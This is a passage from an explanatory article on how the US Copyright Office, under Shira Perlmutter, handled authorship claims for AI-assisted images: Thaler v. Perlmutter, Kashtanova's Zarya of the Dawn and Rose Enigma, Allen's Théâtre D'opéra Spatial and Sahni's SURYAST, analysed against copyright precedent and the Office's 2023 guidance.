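# US Copyright Office decisions on AI-assisted images under Shira Perlmutter: Zarya of the Dawn, Théâtre D'opéra Spatial and SURYAST

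## How the Copyright Office decides who is an author

In 2023 the United States Copyright Office, then led by Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, decided three claims of authorship by people who had made images with artificial intelligence tools. In February it narrowed the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kristina Kashtanova. In September it refused to register Jason Allen's image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and in December it refused Ankit Sahni's *SURYAST*. The main question in these disputes is how much control a person must have over what an AI tool produces to be its legal author.

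Under the current statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, a copyright belongs first to the author, and for most works it lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A picture with no author in the legal sense has no copyright, so anyone may copy or sell it.

### Registration, and what happens after a refusal

Copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as a canvas or a computer file, whether or not the Office registers it. Registration is the Office's official record of a copyright claim. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's filing in the Supreme Court, describes its practical benefits. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement in federal court until the Office has registered the work or refused to register it. Some money remedies may be open only to owners who registered before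 the infringement began. A certificate of registration can also serve in court as prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid, so the other side has to disprove its validity.

The statute still lets a refused applicant sue a copier, but the applicant has no registration certificate to present in court and must contend with a written government finding that they have nothing to protect.

An application goes first to a registration specialist, the Office's examiner, who checks whether copyright covers that kind of work and whether the claim meets the other legal requirements. The Office issues a certificate if the claim passes. An applicant who is refused can ask the Office's Registration Program for a first reconsideration, and then the Office's three-member Review Board for a second and final one.

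The process can take more than two years. Sahni applied to register SURYAST on 1 December 2021. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), a specialist wrote to him in February 2022 to ask how he had used the AI tool, and the Office refused the claim that June. He asked for reconsideration in September, and the Office refused again in April 2023. He took the claim to the Review Board in July, and the Board upheld the refusal on 11 December 2023.

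Under the Office's regulations, a Review Board decision is "final agency action", so the applicant has no further appeal inside the Office but can challenge the refusal in a federal district court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows the court to set aside the refusal if it is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law.

Courts give the Office's view less weight than they might once have. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading case on AI authorship, Judge Patricia Millett of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, noted that judges now use their own independent judgment about what a statute means (Millett, 2025). She took that rule from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The Congressional Research Service similarly tells members of Congress in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) that courts sometimes give weight to the Office's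 experience but need not adopt its reading of "authorship".

An applicant is much less free to change their account of the facts. If they tell a court something different from what they told the Office about how they made the picture, the judge may refuse to consider it. Thaler, the plaintiff in Millett's case, lost his most promising argument that way.

### Perlmutter's part

The Copyright Office made these decisions under Perlmutter, but they were not her personal rulings. She did not sign the ones on Zarya or SURYAST. An associate register of copyrights signed the letter on Kashtanova's comic, and three members of the Review Board signed the SURYAST decision: Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel; Maria Strong, its director of policy and international affairs; and Mark Gray, an assistant general counsel. Perlmutter's name appears more prominently in the court papers because people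 who challenge a refusal sue the head of the agency. Thaler's case names her "in her official capacity", and Allen's suit over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* names her too.

Perlmutter has led the Office as Register of Copyrights since 2020. The Trump administration tried to dismiss her on 10 May 2025, two days after the president removed the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Register. She sued, and that September the D.C. Circuit ordered the government to let her keep working (Roll Call, *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter*, 2025). On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left her in post while the case continues, in an order that was "not a ruling on the merits" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026).

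The two sides have kept arguing in the D.C. Circuit since then. Perlmutter filed a new brief there on 31 August (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*), and the administration has again asked the court to let it remove her during the appeal. She was still Register on 7 December 2026, when the US Chamber of Commerce published an interview with her, introduced by Watts (2026) in *Shira Perlmutter Honored for Years of Service to IP Community*. She said in the interview that the 1976 Act can still deal with most current challenges, including AI. None of the five changes to the law she asked for concerns who counts as an author.

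### The human authorship requirement

If the existing statute is enough to decide who is an author, the answer must come from its text and the cases interpreting it. The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" once someone has fixed them in a lasting form (17 U.S.C. § 102(a)), but Congress did not define "author". The Office takes the word to mean a human being, so US copyright protects only what a human being created. This rule is called the human authorship requirement.

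In 1966, well before the Act existed, the Register told Congress that computer technology was raising hard questions of authorship. He wrote that the crucial question was whether a work was "basically one of human authorship, with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and carried out the "traditional elements of authorship". By these elements the Office means the literary, artistic or musical expression in a work and its selection and arrangement. The Office still asks this question about AI images, in almost the same words. In 1973 it added the human authorship requirement to its manual of practice, the *Compendium*. The current edition rules out works by animals and plants, and works from a machine that runs "randomly or automatically" without creative input from a person.

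Courts had considered non-human authorship before AI. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a monkey's copyright claim to photographs it had taken of itself. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the same court ruled on a book whose words both sides attributed to spiritual beings. It held that the revelations could not support a copyright but that human selection and arrangement of them could. The Office later reached a similar compromise over Kashtanova's comic.

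The usual precedent is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1884. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in his studio, and a printing company sold copies. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. The Court disagreed. It found that Sarony had chosen the composition, arrangement and lighting, and that the portrait came from his "own original mental conception", to which he had given visible form.

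People who want copyright in AI images like this case because in it the Court accepted a machine as an artist's instrument within a few decades of the machine's invention. The Office relies on the same case for the second half of its test, which requires an author to give a conception visible form. Sarony did this by arranging Wilde, the props and the light before he exposed the plate. The parties mostly disagree about whether someone who types a prompt, the text instructions given to an image generator, does anything comparable.

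*Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) established that a work needs very little creativity to qualify for copyright. A telephone company claimed copyright in its white pages, and the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical list of subscribers did not qualify. But the standard excludes only works whose creative spark is missing or "so trivial as to be virtually nonexistent".

In a brief to the Supreme Court in Thaler's case, the law professor Bishop (2026) argued that people who write prompts should meet this standard, since courts have long applied *Feist* to the output of software and it requires only a tiny amount of human creativity. Many prompts would meet it as pieces of writing, but Bishop assumes that their creativity carries over to the picture, which is the point in dispute. *Feist* tests how much creativity an author has put into a work, and the Office objects that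 the creativity in a prompt may never reach the picture as the prompter's own expression.

That objection rests on another old rule, probably the hardest for the applicants to overcome. Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, as the Supreme Court said in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) and Congress later wrote into section 102(b) of the Act. In a 1971 Ninth Circuit case, a jeweller who held a copyright in a jewelled bee pin sued a competitor for selling a similar one. The jeweller lost because the copyright covered only the particular design, not the idea of a jewelled pin in the shape of a bee, which anybody may use.

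Suppose a person asks an image generator for a jewelled bee. The person has supplied the idea, but if the generator determined the curve of the wings and the placement of the stones, then under the Office's approach the person has contributed nothing that copyright can protect, however good the idea was. A longer, more exact request comes closer to expression, as does reworking the picture by hand. The old cases don't establish how close a person must come to qualify as an author.

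### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In the first AI case to go through the courts, the applicant, computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had given up any claim to have controlled the picture. In May 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by a system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote on the form that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine".

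The Office refused to register the picture. In both of his requests for reconsideration, Thaler agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that requiring it was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute. He also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, a doctrine that treats an employer as the author of an employee's work. The Review Board replied that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract.

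Thaler then sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. On 18 August 2023 the federal district court in Washington ruled for the Office and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". In court, Thaler also argued for the first time that he was the author because he had instructed and directed the machine. The judge would not consider this argument because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office from the start.

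The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld that ruling on 18 March 2025. Millett relied mainly on other provisions of the Act. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright term is measured from the author's death. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, a transfer needs a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people use.

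Millett reasoned that the Copyright Act read as a whole fits only human authors, though no single provision is a condition of authorship. Her reading therefore allows for human authors who have no children, and for married women in the nineteenth century, who wrote copyrightable books when the law did not let them own the copyrights. She added that the Office had its human authorship rule before 1976, and inferred that Congress had adopted the rule along with the word "author". She did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so it remains open whether Congress could extend copyright to machine-made work by amending the Act.

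Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case in October 2025. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reported that his supporters told the justices a ruling now would save other courts a lot of needless litigation. Opposing him for the government, Sauer and colleagues narrowed his question to an image "for which no human author had been identified". Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, saw this as a strategic move to confine the case to its unusual facts and leave the hard problems of human and AI collaboration for later. On 2 March 2026 the Court refused to hear the case, which sets no precedent. The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, but it binds only the federal courts of that circuit.

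The D.C. Circuit's ruling settles only the easy case, in which a machine is said to have worked alone, whereas Kashtanova, Allen and Sahni all say that they determined how their pictures turned out. Millett wrote that a work made with AI can still have copyright if its author is human, and she described that human as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". She set aside what she called "line-drawing disagreements" about how much of a work the AI contributed, a passage quoted in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Copyright For AI-Created Artwork*. The case therefore leaves open how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool. The Office had already had to answer that question two years earlier, when it looked again at Kashtanova's comic.

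## Zarya of the Dawn and the 2023 registration guidance

*Zarya of the Dawn* is an 18-page comic that follows a non-binary person named Zarya through a series of post-apocalyptic worlds, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova, who uses they/them pronouns, wrote the words and made the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They applied for registration on 15 September 2022. The Office registered the comic the same day, according to the law firm Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*. The application named Kashtanova as the author, did not mention AI, and did not exclude any part of the comic from the copyright claim.

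Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and wrote that they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the comic. The Office disagreed, as it had learned about Midjourney only after registering the comic, from Kashtanova's social media posts and the press coverage. On 28 October it notified Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless they showed that the comic was the product of human authorship.

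Their lawyer, Van Lindberg, replied on 21 November. He argued mainly that Midjourney was a tool and that Kashtanova was the author of every image they had made with it. Even if the Office rejected that, he argued, the comic qualified as a compilation because Kashtanova had chosen and arranged the text and pictures. He also said Kashtanova had entered "hundreds or thousands" of prompts and that some images had taken more than a year from conception to completion.

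On 23 January 2023, before the Office had answered, its online records listed the registration as cancelled. The Office blamed a system error, as IPWatchdog reported in *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023).

### The letter of 21 February 2023

The actual decision came four weeks later in a letter from Robert Kasunic, an associate register of copyrights. The Office cancelled the registration because Kashtanova had supplied "inaccurate and incomplete information", and replaced it with a narrower one.

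The Office accepted that Kashtanova was the author of the text, because they had written all of it without any AI program. It also accepted that they had selected, cropped, framed and positioned the images to tell a story. Copyright can protect this kind of selection, coordination and arrangement, as it did in the *Urantia* case. But the Office found that the individual Midjourney images had no human author, and it excluded them.

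Kashtanova had also edited two of the images in Photoshop. In one, they had reworked Zarya's lips and mouth, but the Office found the changes too minor and imperceptible to supply the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. According to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, the Office reached no conclusion on the other image because it did not have the original Midjourney version and could not tell what Kashtanova had added. The law firm inferred that more expressive editing would probably qualify for protection.

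According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, the replacement certificate covers the text, and the selection, coordination and arrangement of that text and "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". A publisher who reprinted the whole comic would therefore infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but someone who sold a single portrait of Zarya as a poster probably would not. Manatt warned that creators in this position would find it harder to stop copying and to license their work.

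### How the Office understood Midjourney

The Office based its refusal on an account of how a prompt becomes a picture. *No Copyright for Certain AI-Generated Works, but Maybe Yes for Others*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the main passages.

Midjourney breaks a user's prompt into small pieces called tokens, which it can compare with its training data. It does not process grammar and sentences as a person would. It starts with random visual noise, like television static, and refines it in line with the tokens until an image appears. The first prompt produces four images, and the user can ask for variations on one of them or change the words and try again. Because the starting noise is random, nobody can be sure what picture a prompt will produce.

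The Office concluded that a prompt may "influence" the image but "does not dictate a specific result". In *Burrow-Giles*, the Oscar Wilde photograph case, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "actually formed the picture" and was its "inventive or master mind". The Office reasoned that Midjourney users do not meet that description because there is a "significant distance" between what they ask for and what Midjourney produces. An artist who edits a picture in Photoshop decides what to change, which tool to use and how far to go, but the Office found that Midjourney users have no comparable control over the first image or any later one.

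The Copyright Office considered one of Kashtanova's prompts, which asked for "a holographic elderly white woman named Raya" with curly hair, inside a spaceship, in a cinematic style. The Office reasoned that if Kashtanova had sent those instructions to an illustrator, the illustrator would have been the author, unless the picture was a work made for hire. Kashtanova also could not have claimed images found by typing the same words into a search engine, however well the images matched what Kashtanova had in mind.

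The comparison between Midjourney and a hired illustrator is inexact. A client who commissions an illustration is not its author partly because the illustrator is the author. With Midjourney, nobody else can claim authorship, so the Office's reasoning leaves the picture with no copyright owner.

Kashtanova's long effort did not help them either, because courts have rejected "sweat of the brow", or hard work alone, as a basis for copyright. The Office treated the hundreds of intermediate images as a sign that Kashtanova had little control, since a person who could direct the result would not have needed so many attempts.

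The Office limited its decision to the facts of Kashtanova's use of Midjourney. It wrote that other AI products may "operate differently than Midjourney does". The decision could therefore be different for other software, and Manatt thought that even another version of Midjourney might give users enough control.

### Control and prediction

Lindberg published his objections within days in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023), arguing that the Office had applied the wrong legal standard. *Feist* requires a "modicum of creativity" but does not require artists to foresee what their tools will produce. Jackson Pollock could not predict how his paint would fall. The sounds in a performance of John Cage's silent piece *4'33"* are whatever the audience and surroundings happen to produce. Some famous photographs caught their subjects by accident and still have copyright.

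He also thought the Office had misunderstood the technology. He argued that typing "cute purple dinosaur" into Midjourney always produces a cute purple dinosaur, never a motorcycle, and that with more input an artist can control the picture's subject, lighting, layout and feel.

The argument from *Feist* has the same weakness as Bishop's brief in Thaler's case, since the Office had not said that Kashtanova's prompts were too uncreative to qualify. The purple dinosaur, like the jewelled bee, is only an idea. Lindberg's argument that control increases with detail is stronger.

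The Volokh Conspiracy post took a similar view. In the *Urantia* case, people had chosen and worded the questions they put to the supposed spirits, and the court counted this towards human authorship of the book. The post suggested that, by analogy, prompts might suffice if they are detailed enough to contribute expression, though the user might also have to select and arrange the results.

Morrison Foerster criticized the Office more sharply, for treating control and prediction as the same thing. The firm accepted that an author must control the work, and traced that requirement to *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000. But it argued that people can predict many things outside their control, and that artists often control work whose results they cannot predict. It cited the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who held that artists discover what they are expressing as they work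 rather than carrying out a finished plan. The firm conceded that a court might still distinguish Pollock's kind of unpredictability from Midjourney's.

Neither critic was neutral, since Lindberg was Kashtanova's lawyer in the case and lawyers from Morrison Foerster worked on Kashtanova's next application. But they were right about prediction, and the U.S. Copyright Office later said much the same. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

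This correction does not entitle Kashtanova to copyright in the images. Pollock chose each colour and moved his own arm, so he shaped the painting by hand even where he could not foresee the details. A person who enters a prompt does not shape the picture in this way, and the Office could have refused to register the images for that reason without mentioning prediction.

Some commentators outside the Office also favoured a strict rule. Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), from the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, argued that AI output should have no copyright without significant and direct human creative input. It said a simple text prompt should not be enough, but admitted that the exact threshold was unclear. That uncertainty matters here because Kashtanova had done much more than enter one simple prompt.

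In *Copyright Office Issues Opinion Letter on Copyright in AI-Generated Images* (2023), Authors Alliance called the decision "quite significant" because AI art had just caught the public's attention and the letter showed how the Office regarded artists who rely on AI image programs. In comments to the Office that October, the group wrote that works made with these tools could qualify as human-authored if the tools came to give creators more control. Like the Office, it based its position on the technology of the time.

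### The guidance of March 2023

The Office had told the court in Thaler's case that it was preparing guidance on registering works made with AI, from which Lindberg inferred that some amount of human involvement must be enough. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) took effect on 16 March, about three weeks after the Zarya letter, which had decided a single claim. Perlmutter signed the guidance herself. In it, the Office explained to all applicants how it would treat their claims.

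Under the guidance, the Office evaluates AI material using the Register's 1966 question and the *Burrow-Giles* test of whether an author gave visible form to a conception. The answer depends on how the tool works and how the person used it, so the Office decides case by case.

The Office's general position on prompts, though, was that a person who supplies only a prompt is not the author of the complex picture, text or piece of music the system returns, because the system has determined the expression. The Office gave the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem on that subject, but the software will determine the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

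The Office repeated its comparison with a commissioned artist and concluded that users lack "ultimate creative control" over how current systems interpret prompts. It added that a creative prompt may have its own copyright, but that this does not extend to the output. It did not limit the policy to systems that accept prompts of a particular length or complexity, which weakened the case of Jason Allen, who had used at least 624 prompts.

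Under the guidance, applicants can register work containing AI-generated material in two main ways. They can select or arrange the material creatively enough that the whole becomes an original work, as Kashtanova had done with the comic, or they can modify it so much that the changes qualify for copyright. In both cases, copyright covers only what the human contributed. The Office stressed that it did not object to technology itself, noting that a person who edits an image in Photoshop remains the author of the edited image and that a musician may use guitar pedals.

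Applicants must also disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what a human contributed. They must disclaim any AI-generated content that is more than de minimis (too small to matter). They should not list the AI tool, or the company behind it, as an author. Applicants who are unsure how to fill in the form can simply state that the work contains AI material, and the Office will contact them.

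The duty to disclose AI-generated material also applies to people who applied before the guidance. Someone with a pending application should tell the Office what the application left out. Someone who already has a certificate should file a supplementary registration, which corrects the public record. If they do not, the Office may cancel the registration. In an infringement suit, a court may disregard the registration if the owner knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known.

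These rules rely heavily on applicants' honesty. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, and it found out about Zarya because Kashtanova had talked about Midjourney in public.

### Rose Enigma

On 21 March 2023, five days after the guidance took effect, Kashtanova's lawyers published a letter supporting a new application for *Rose Enigma*, a picture of a young cyborg woman with roses growing out of her head. This time Kashtanova had started with a pen drawing of a face topped with flowers. They fed the drawing and a prompt to Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective, as Hu (2023) reported in *Artist Seeks Copyright Of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing*.

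Center for Art Law's *Rose Enigma* (2023) explains the choices behind the prompt. Kashtanova put "roses" in several sets of parentheses, which made Stable Diffusion give the word more weight. They asked for "photorealism" and "hyper realism" because they wanted something like a highly realistic painting. They added "cinematic lighting" to get the harsh, dramatic shadows they had come to like as a professional photographer.

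Kashtanova's lawyers answered the Zarya letter's objection about unpredictability. "The image Kashtanova created is not random," they wrote, and anyone who used the same models with the same text and drawing would get the same picture. They argued that Kashtanova was the author, having "forced" Stable Diffusion to realise their mental conception. But a repeatable result does not show who determined its details, because a machine can produce the same details every time without the user having chosen them.

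Center for Art Law still described the application as pending in December 2023. The Office did register the picture, and its 2025 report sets out the terms. Kashtanova had disclaimed "any non-human expression" in the final image. The Office limited the registration to Kashtanova's "unaltered human pictorial authorship", and only where a viewer can clearly see it in the copy Kashtanova sent in and tell it apart from what the software added.

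In practice, the registration covers the parts of the pen drawing that are still visible in the finished picture. The Office listed the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. It counted the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background, as non-human expression. The registration does not cover the realism or the dramatic lighting, although Kashtanova had asked for both in the prompt.

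## The refusals of Théâtre D'opéra Spatial and SURYAST

Kashtanova secured a registration for *Rose Enigma* by giving up any claim to what the software had added. Jason Allen refused to do the same for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and the Office rejected his whole claim. Ankit Sahni's *SURYAST* was a harder case because he started with a photograph he had taken, and its composition is still visible in the finished picture.

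### How Allen made his picture

Allen, a video game designer in Pueblo, Colorado, made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022. It shows figures in long gowns in an ornate hall, facing a huge round window. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, he spent roughly 80 hours on it and won first place and $300 in the Colorado State Fair's digital arts competition. The win became controversial when he mentioned online that he had used Midjourney. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reports that Allen maintains he was open about this from the beginning, but the judges said they found out only afterwards. The fair now makes artists disclose whether they used AI.

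Allen applied for registration on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about his use of Midjourney from the press coverage, much as it did with Zarya. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's brief in the lawsuit Allen eventually brought, describes the Office's later dealings with him. The examiner asked for his exact prompts. Allen refused and gave a general description of them instead, later saying that sharing them could be like "explaining a magic trick".

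Katten's *Copyright Office Holds That 600+ Prompt Iterations Are Not Enough 'Human Authorship'*, a law firm's account of the case, reprints the Review Board's summary of that description. Allen began with a "big picture description" of the subject and added a second one so that Midjourney would combine two ideas. He then specified the genre, how lifelike the picture should be, its use of colour, its composition, and its style or era. He included professional art terms to set the tone, and a writing technique of his own meant to make the image "pop". He ended with parameters, which are optional Midjourney settings for things like the image's shape.

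Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. He chose one of the resulting images, had Midjourney make four variations on it, and picked the one he found acceptable.

He then enlarged that image with Midjourney's upscaler and used Photoshop to remove flaws and add some new visual content. Finally, he enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, a program that increases an image's resolution.

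### The ruling of 5 September 2023

The examiner wrote that Allen had "added new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image, and that the Office would consider registering his additions if he limited his claim to them. Allen declined. The Office then refused the application because the picture contained "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from him and from Midjourney, the law blog IP Update reported.

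At the first reconsideration, the Office accepted that the Photoshop edits contained enough original authorship for registration, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Registration to Award-Winning Work Made with Midjourney*. It still refused the claim because Allen sought copyright in the entire picture.

In his second request, Allen argued that he was the author of the Midjourney image itself. He said he had adjusted the scene, selected portions to focus on and dictated the tone. The Review Board disagreed, concluding that his "sole contribution" to that image was entering the text prompt that produced it. It accepted that writing prompts can be creative, but found that a prompt does not form the picture. It thought most of the expression came from Midjourney's training data and random starting noise.

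The Board gave Allen no credit for the number of attempts. As in the Zarya letter, it took the repetition as a sign of how little control he had.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because photographers also take hundreds of frames, keep one and still count as its authors. But photographers have some influence over the details of the frame they keep, and Allen could not demonstrate that he had any over his image. A prompt that fixed the position of each figure and the direction of the light would have been better evidence of this than the number 624, and only Allen could have produced it. In its brief, the US Copyright Office notes that Allen did not say, even in his general description, that he had specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the placement of the light sources.

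The Board decided that Allen was not the author of the Midjourney image, then considered how much of it was left in the final picture. It found that the image "remains in substantial form", so the AI-generated content was well above de minimis. The Board said that later cases might be closer calls, but that the importance of the AI material to this picture was obvious. Because Allen would not disclaim that material, the Board refused the whole claim, including the parts he had made by hand.

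The Board dealt more quickly with Allen's other arguments. He invoked fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The Board replied that fair use concerns how people use existing works and does not determine whether a new one qualifies for copyright. He also complained that the disclosure rules were a burden, and the Board pointed out that the words "generated by artificial intelligence" would satisfy them.

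Allen also said that the Office was passing a value judgment on certain tools, and that its approach would leave a "void of ownership". The Board answered that the Constitution and the Copyright Act exclude works by non-humans. This is a sound reason for refusing a claim, since an agency cannot rewrite the statute, but it does not resolve Allen's practical complaint.

### What a disclaimer would have given him

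Allen could have sought registration of his Photoshop changes if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. The examiner and the first reconsideration both sided with him on whether those changes could be registered. The Review Board said that it had too little information about the edits to decide, and that he could file a new application with a disclaimer. In its 2026 brief, the government told the court that he "likely could have successfully registered" the picture with a disclaimer.

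The certificate would have covered very little of what people admire in the picture. It would have excluded the subjects, poses, composition and lighting, which the same brief describes as nearly identical before and after Allen's edits. Someone who copied the scene without his retouching would probably not have infringed anything. But because he refused the disclaimer, Allen got no registration at all, only the chance to claim copyright in the whole picture in court.

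### How RAGHAV works

Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, made SURYAST (Hindi for "sunset") with an app called RAGHAV. He started with a photograph he had taken on his phone in 2020, which showed the outline of a building under an evening sky.

In his US application, he named himself as author of "photograph, 2-D artwork" and RAGHAV as author of "2-D artwork". He listed the app's year of birth as 2020 and described its contribution as a work made for hire.

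Sources differ on who created the RAGHAV app. Chawla writes in *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US* that Sahni commissioned it and that its name stands for "Robust Artificially Intelligent Graphics and Art Visualizer". Music Publishers Canada (2026) describes Sahni as its developer, but his own lawyers named Raghav Gupta as its creator in a Canadian court case over the same picture. The Review Board had no evidence of who created it. Sahni had not claimed to have built RAGHAV, so the Board gave him no credit for its design or for the choice of its training images.

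RAGHAV uses neural style transfer, a machine-learning method that makes a new image with the content of one picture and the style of another. It follows a version of the method that Golnaz Ghiasi and colleagues at Google published in 2017. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's decision, which relies on a 17-page explanation from Sahni, RAGHAV's neural network first learned to recognise images from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures. The early layers of such a network detect simple features such as edges, and the later ones detect more complex textures and patterns. RAGHAV's network then trained on a second set of "content and style images" to learn style transfer.

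To use the app, a person supplies a base image, a style image and a number that sets the strength of the effect. The software extracts the main shapes and their layout from the base image, and characteristic colours, textures and brushstrokes from the style image. It then generates a new image that renders the shapes in the borrowed style. The higher the number, the more the style overrides the detail of the base image.

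Sahni used his photograph as the base and Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style. He did not tell the Office which number he had chosen for the amount of style transfer, and he did not claim to have changed the picture after RAGHAV generated it.

This is a different process from Allen's, because RAGHAV begins with two finished pictures, one of which was Sahni's own work.

### The three inputs

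In December 2023, the Review Board found that none of the inputs made Sahni the author of the resulting image. It treated the photograph as a separate work because he had fixed it before RAGHAV generated anything. He could register the photograph separately.

His choice of *The Starry Night*, which is long out of copyright, contributed only the idea of a version of his photograph in that painting's style. The idea was not unusual either. The *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, filed by the public interest clinic CIPPIC in its Canadian case against Sahni, cites an affidavit that the painting is a common choice for style transfer and is often included as a default example.

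The Board held that picking a single value for the strength of a style is too trivial to count as authorship under *Feist*. Sahni had argued that his combination was one of "nearly infinite permutations", but the Board answered that it was still only an idea for a picture, and that RAGHAV had determined how to blend the photograph with the painting.

### An assistive tool

Sahni's lawyer put three arguments to the Board. He first argued that RAGHAV was an assistive tool, comparable to a camera, a digital tablet or photo-editing software. He said the app mechanically applied the colours, shapes and style Sahni directed, just as Photoshop applies red or blue shades at a user's command.

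The Board thought this description "inaccurately minimizes RAGHAV's role". Photoshop applies the colour its user chooses, but Sahni had not told RAGHAV where to put each colour or brushstroke. The Google paper describes a model that predicts how to render styles absent from its training data, based partly on the styles it was trained on.

The argument also conflicted with what Sahni had said earlier. In 2022 he told the Office that he had named RAGHAV as co-author because its contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. After the first refusal he asked to remove it as an author, and by July 2023 his lawyer was calling it a "filter". The Board also noted that Sahni had said elsewhere that "Raghav chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette", though it did not base its decision on this.

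Sahni has since returned to the original version in Canada. His *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, filed in July 2025, argues that RAGHAV exercises skill and judgment and is "actively making decisions" about colour combinations and brushstrokes. Canadian law is different, and lawyers adapt their arguments to the court, but the two versions conflict over whether Sahni or the software decided how the picture would look, which is a question of fact.

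The inconsistency did not decide the American case. The Board wrote that it would have refused registration even if RAGHAV were a filter, because setting a filter's strength is not creative enough either.

### What survives from the photograph

Sahni's second argument was better. He said his authorship was visible in SURYAST itself, in the sunset, the clouds, the contours of the building, the Van Gogh style, and a composition in which the sky fills the upper two thirds. He had decided on most of these when he took the photograph.

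The Board replied that these elements appeared because RAGHAV is designed to generate an image with the same content as its base image. It said Sahni did not control whether the elements appeared, where they appeared or what colours they had.

This is the least convincing passage in the decision. The Board is right about the colours, but its own description of the software supports Sahni on the layout. If the app keeps the content of the base image, a photographer who frames a building under a large sky has a good deal of control over where both end up. A person created the layout of SURYAST, whereas software composed the images in Zarya and Allen's Midjourney image from words.

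### The derivative-work reasoning

The Board also gave a reason that does not depend on denying that control. A derivative work is a new work that adapts an earlier one, and under section 103(b) of the Act its copyright covers only what the adapter added. The Board treated SURYAST as an adaptation of the photograph, so it considered only what was new, which was the rendering in Van Gogh's style. RAGHAV had produced that rendering, so there was no human authorship left to register.

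In his third argument, Sahni tried to avoid this subtraction. He argued that SURYAST was not a derivative work because it was not "substantially similar" to the photograph. He called the photograph "an early stage of what would ultimately become the Work", like a painter's sketch, and asked the Board to consider his creative input in both together. The Board held that the photograph was a preexisting work because he had fixed it separately.

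The comparison with a sketch is partly persuasive, since artists often prepare a painting in stages and get credit for the whole work. But a painter who makes a sketch usually paints the picture too, whereas Sahni did the first stage himself and used RAGHAV for the second.

His arguments also conflict. He had to say that the photograph's main features survived in SURYAST to show that his authorship was visible, but he also had to deny that the two pictures were substantially similar to show that SURYAST was not derivative. That denial could also hurt him in an infringement suit. He may own a valid copyright in the photograph, and someone who copied SURYAST might infringe it by copying the composition, but courts generally require substantial similarity for infringement.

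Managing IP's *Weekly take* criticised the Office for raising the derivative-work ground only when Sahni asked for reconsideration, although the Office had known from the beginning that the picture came from a photograph. The complaint is fair, but the delay probably did him little harm, because he was able to answer the point in a second request, and did. Managing IP's more serious criticism was that the Office had still not explained how much human creativity is enough, so that applicants were "taking a shot in the dark".

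### Whether Sahni did more than the others

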